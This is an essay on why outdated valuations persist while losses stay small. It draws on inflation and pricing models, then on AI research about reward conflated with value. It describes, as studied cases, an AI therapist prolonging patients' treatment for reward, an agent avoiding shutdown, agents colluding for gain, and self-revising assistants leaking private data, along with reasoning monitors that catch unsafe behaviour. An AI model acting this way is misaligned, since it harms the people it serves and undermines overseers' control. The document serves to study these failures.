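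Each setting would need many runs, because identical set-ups in the puzzle experiments sometimes ended in opposite ways. These runs would still not take much computing time. In the study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an ordinary run of 400 million steps in Keys and Chests took about an hour on one graphics processor, and the main experiments took about 1,200 hours in total. Ten runs of that length at each combination of six sizes of loss and three frequencies would take about 180 hours, which leaves time to train the cases with the smallest losses for much longer.

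## What happens when an outdated value starts to matter

A stale valuation may cause very small losses for years, then large ones when circumstances change. Whoever bears the large losses has more reason to correct the error, so it might persist only while the losses are small. Inflation offers a test of this idea, because the losses from ignoring it have risen and fallen over the decades.

### Firms that ignore inflation while it is low

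In *Near Rational Wage and Price Setting and the Long Run Phillips Curve*, Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (2000) modelled an economy in which some firms fully account for expected inflation when they set wages and prices, while others underweight or ignore it. In *Options for Stabilization Policy* (2001), they attributed this to firms and workers facing more relevant information than they can process, which leads them to overlook inflation when it is low and concentrate on it when it is high.

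A firm that ignores inflation still responds to current conditions in its labour market whenever it sets wages, so its pay trails the average by only a small percentage, and the gap doesn't build up from year to year. The profit it forgoes is negligible when inflation is low but grows as inflation rises. If the firm's error is proportional to inflation, the loss grows with the square of inflation, so inflation of 6% costs it nine times as much as inflation of 2%. Some firms lose more than others, so firms start to take full account of inflation at different inflation rates, and all of them do so once inflation is high enough.

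The evidence for this switch comes from American data for 1954 to 1999. If every firm adjusts fully, an extra percentage point of expected inflation should add a full point to actual inflation. Bryan and Palmqvist (2005), in *Testing near-rationality using detailed survey data*, report that estimates of this effect averaged 1.00 for periods of high inflation, when mean inflation was 6.3%, and 0.25 for periods of low inflation, when it was 2.0%. In a separate analysis that let the effect vary over time, William Brainard and George Perry found that it rose with the high inflation of the 1970s and later fell again. Firms seem to have stopped allowing for inflation once ignoring it cost them little.

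Bryan and Palmqvist doubt that these estimates are evidence of near-rationality specifically. If some people simply expected inflation to match the central bank's target, for example, the estimated effect would also be below 1 when inflation was low. They therefore looked at surveys of American and Swedish households' inflation expectations. In the model, average expectations should be too low when inflation is moderate and become accurate as it rises, but the surveys generally didn't follow this pattern.

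This isn't conclusive, because Akerlof and colleagues mainly studied how people use their expectations, not how they form them. A manager may know that inflation is 2% and still leave it out when setting pay. Bryan and Palmqvist also point out that the model doesn't specify what makes a firm switch, or whether a brief rise in inflation would be enough.

*The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges (Revised)* (Pfäuti, 2025) supports the general idea with newer data, showing that attention to inflation doubles once inflation passes 4%. In an earlier version, *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (2023), which uses a survey of American consumers from 1978 to 2023, the measure of attention rises from about 0.18 to 0.36. Supply shocks also have stronger and longer-lasting effects on inflation when attention is high, so corrections that are sensible for each person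 can worsen inflation for everyone.

In Akerlof and colleagues' model, too, correcting the error can hurt other people. Firms that underweight inflation let their wages and prices fall slightly behind, so they sell and hire more, and their low prices leave customers with more to spend elsewhere. As inflation rises further, more firms adjust fully and the extra jobs disappear. In most of the estimates, unemployment is lowest when inflation is between 1.5% and 3%, where it is 0.5 to 3 percentage points lower than at zero or high inflation. Lundborg and Sacklén (2006) applied the model to Sweden in *Low-inflation Targeting and Long-run Unemployment* and concluded that raising the inflation target from 2% to 4% would reduce long-run unemployment by several points.

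Akerlof and Dickens (2007) explain in *Unfinished Business in the Macroeconomics of Low Inflation* why such a small error in wages matters so much. If ignoring inflation holds real wages down by 1%, unemployment falls by about two percentage points, up to ten times as much as studies of employers' demand for labour would suggest. Those studies hold total income and other firms' prices fixed, whereas here they all change together. In the benchmark simulation, permanently reducing inflation from 2.6% to zero adds 1.5 percentage points to unemployment.

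Firms therefore correct an outdated value in response to their own losses, regardless of the effect on employment. The correction also depends on firms resetting their wages periodically, which gives them chances to notice the loss and respond.

### Sellers who keep buyers from reconsidering

An error may last longer if someone else benefits from it. In the model in *Behavioral Sticky Prices* (Rebelo, Santana and Teles, 2025), households make errors in how much they buy, and sellers influence whether those households reconsider.

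A household in this model tries to work out how much of each product to buy, but gets the amounts slightly wrong. While a product's price stays the same, the household repeats its earlier decision. A new price is unfamiliar, so the household thinks again and settles on a new amount, with a new error. It reconsiders when its uncertainty about the best amount exceeds a threshold, which is higher when thinking takes more effort and when other products are close substitutes. Like the overtrained rat, the household acts on how unsure it is, which may have little to do with how much it is losing.

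Each seller knows whether its customers are buying more or less than they should. It keeps the price fixed if they are buying too much, so that they won't reconsider, and changes it slightly if they are buying too little, hoping for a better result. The errors that survive therefore favour the sellers whose prices stay fixed and don't average out as random errors would.

Firms correct an outdated price because of their own losses, not their buyers'. If costs rise by more than about 12%, nearly every firm raises its price, because its profit margin at the old price has become very small or disappeared. Costs must fall by about 19% before nearly all firms adjust, since a firm with strong demand can keep its old price and still do well. This helps explain why prices tend to respond faster to cost increases than to cost decreases.

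In a version of the model that fits estimates of this difference between rising and falling prices, the loss to households is only 0.07% of consumption, or $28 a year for a household that spends $40,000. Rebelo and colleagues give Netflix as an example. Its standard plan cost $7.99 a month from November 2010 until May 2014, when the company began charging new subscribers $8.99 but kept existing ones at the old price for two more years. This fits the model, though a company that merely feared angering customers might have done the same.

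A company that sells AI services could have a similar reason not to correct a stale valuation. If customers pay by the word, a model that checks its work more often than necessary raises their bills and the company's revenue. This comparison is an inference, and competition from a cheaper model could remove the incentive.

### When the loss arrives all at once

In both economic models, the loss grows gradually, so someone can react while it is still moderate. In the stepping-stone example from Marklund and colleagues, the loss jumps straight from zero to its maximum.

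As before, the agent crosses a stone with a reward of −1 to reach a goal worth 100, then returns to the waiting state, or "common state", which it has a 0.01 chance of leaving at each step. Repeating this loop earns an average of about 0.97 per step, while staying on the stone earns −1 per step.

Although standing on the stone is unpleasant in itself, it is a valuable position because the goal is only one step away. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with reward functions that mix up the two, so that

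faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here β is the degree of conflation, which ranges from just above 0, where the function is almost entirely true reward, to 1, where it is pure value. Multiplying the faulty reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best.

If we set the value of the common state at 0, the stone is worth about 97 and the goal about 99. A conflation of 1% then raises the stone's reward from −1 to about −0.02, and a conflation of 2% raises it to 0.96, but neither changes what the agent does. Its behavior changes when the stone's reward passes 0.99, at a conflation of about 2.03%. At 2.1% the reward is 1.06, and the agent stays on the stone forever.

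The agent's policy switches all at once because an agent that sometimes stays and sometimes moves receives a weighted average of the two pure policies' rewards. Whichever pure policy scores higher on the faulty reward therefore also outscores every mixture. So the true loss jumps from zero to 1.97 per step at the switching point, which is not a second-order loss. A similar jump occurred earlier in choices between separate options that were all equally far apart.

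The conflation needed to cause the switch can be very small:

| Reward at the goal | Average wait in the common state | Best average reward | Conflation at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 steps | 0.75 | 22% |
| 100 | 100 steps | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.2% |

Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the conflation, the best policy under the faulty reward earns −1 per step if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

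### How far the example carries over

The theorem covers only this three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in other environments that have both high-reward states the agent can't visit often and valuable, easily revisited states whose reward is well below average. If the wait in the common state lasted only one step, for instance, the stone's reward would have to exceed 50 before staying there became the better choice.

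Marklund and colleagues describe an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. A patient might practise resisting the urge to wash their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. If the reward function has learned from the choices of human therapists, it probably gives some reward for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could get more reward by prompting one-minute successes indefinitely than by curing them. Marklund and colleagues point out that a provider would notice this and fix it, but the same thing could then happen with another step in the treatment.

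Another of their examples is an agent whose owner wants it to shut down. If each step towards shutdown earns a little reward, the agent may stay on to keep taking such steps. It would then avoid shutdown because it had been taught to value the preparations, whereas the usual worry is that an agent will avoid shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve anything else.

Developers can conflate reward with value without making an obvious mistake. They often learn a reward function by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer and assuming that the preferred clip contained more reward. But people also prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, and the comparisons cover every state, the standard method learns the value function itself. The degree of conflation is then 1, and in the three-state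 world with a 0.01 chance of leaving the common state, any goal reward above about 1.01 leaves the agent stuck on the stone. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

All of this concerns an agent that perfectly maximises a faulty reward function. A stale valuation inside a trained agent is different, because training may still use the correct reward. If an agent got stuck on the stone during such training, it would lose almost 2 a step, and the first time it moved on it would collect 100. This difference is a strong signal that should correct the error quickly, unless the agent never tries to leave. But if training uses the faulty reward, there is no such signal, and more training only makes the agent better at staying put.

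### When circumstances change after training

A faulty valuation can also be harmless throughout training and become harmful later. Suppose an agent finishes training with every reward valued correctly except the stone, which it values at 0.5 a step. With an average wait of 100 steps, this is below the switching point of 0.99, so the agent still behaves optimally. After training, the average wait gets longer and the agent replans. The switching point falls to 0.5 when the wait reaches 199 steps. At 250 steps, the best policy would still earn about 0.39 a step, but this agent stays on the stone and earns −1 a step.

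This extension of the example is an inference, but it follows directly from the formula. The agent's valuation of the stone never changed, and no test of the agent's choices at the original wait could have revealed the error. The ability to re-plan made the outcome worse, because an agent that repeated its old habits would have kept moving and lost nothing.

Once training has ended, the agent stays as it is unless somebody decides to correct it. The economists' threshold rule fits this decision better than it fits training itself, because a new training run has a fixed cost. The developer also bears only part of the loss. Suppose retraining costs $1 million and the developer bears 1% of the loss from a stale valuation, while customers and others bear the rest. The developer then gains from retraining only when the total loss passes $100 million. If the loss is second-order, the error at that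 point is ten times the error that would justify retraining if the developer bore the whole loss. Mankiw found the same gap between private and social loss in firms' prices, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI models.

Developers also retrain models for other reasons, and they can then correct old valuations with little extra work, like a firm that is already changing its price. This works only if the new training includes the new circumstances, which in the example are waits of more than 199 steps.

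Retraining also works better against gradual losses than sudden ones. A second-order loss grows gradually, so a developer who watches for it can act when it reaches the threshold. With the agent on the stone, the developer gets no such warning, because the loss is zero until the wait reaches 199 steps. Someone would have to know the switching point in advance or notice the change in behaviour soon after it happened.

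### Whether agents that keep learning would correct themselves

An agent that kept learning after release wouldn't have to wait for a new training run, but it would learn only from the feedback it received. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested this with language models that solved maths problems and saw a record of their earlier results. Using a coding tool subtracted 0.7 from the reward, and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

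The models worked through easy problems, then faced hard ones. After five rounds, a small model that Han and colleagues had trained to use the tool reduced its tool use from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Under the stated reward values, it saved about 0.20 per hard problem by using the tool less but lost 0.70 by getting fewer answers right. The change therefore lowered the model's reward by its own measure, and it happened because the model's recent experience contained only easy problems. Learning in deployment had replaced the better valuation of the tool from training with an outdated one.

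The same model's accuracy fell less without the extra training, from 54.8% to 50.3%. Accuracy went up and down between rounds, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain. The models' weights never changed, and feedback from hard problems might have restored the use of the tool.

In another experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged more collusion, even among agents the researchers had trained not to collude. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it. The agents thus corrected the behaviour when it lost them capital, but their rewards did not account for any harm the collusion might do to others.

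Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied such unmeasured harm more directly in *SEABench*. They gave AI assistants access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. After each task, the assistants could revise their own instructions, memory or tools. They saw feedback on whether they had completed the task, but never on whether they had done so safely. Later, with these revisions switched off, the researchers gave the assistants new tasks that they could complete without breaking any safety rule.

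In one case, an assistant adopted a new standing instruction because of feedback on a task. The instruction was useful for that task, but in a later one it led the assistant to disclose access information that the recipient didn't need. An otherwise identical assistant that hadn't revised itself kept the information private. Across three language models and three kinds of revision, the assistants that revised themselves completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. In every comparison, they had safety failures that the unrevised assistants did not have.

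We can't estimate from these results how common such failures are, because Das and colleagues deliberately searched for tasks on which the revised assistant failed and the unrevised one stayed safe, and they used other language models to judge the results. The assistants' weights stayed the same here too. But the experiment separates the two kinds of loss. A revision that kept the assistant from completing tasks would have led to bad feedback and another attempt. A revision that made it leak private information drew no bad feedback, so more learning from the same feedback would not have discouraged the leaks.

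Someone outside the learning process can sometimes supply the missing signal. Das and colleagues found that the difference in safety also appeared in the assistants' written reasoning, and that monitoring this reasoning could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms.

Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, suggests that agents should instead keep learning what people want while they act, especially when a mistake could be serious. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A genie that was unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant his food as well. An agent on the stepping stone could ask whether it should still be there. The feedback would then include a harm it had previously left out, but only if the agent was unsure enough to ask, and an agent whose valuation has worked well for a long time may not be. Van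 Roy notes that developers still need methods of this kind that work at scale.
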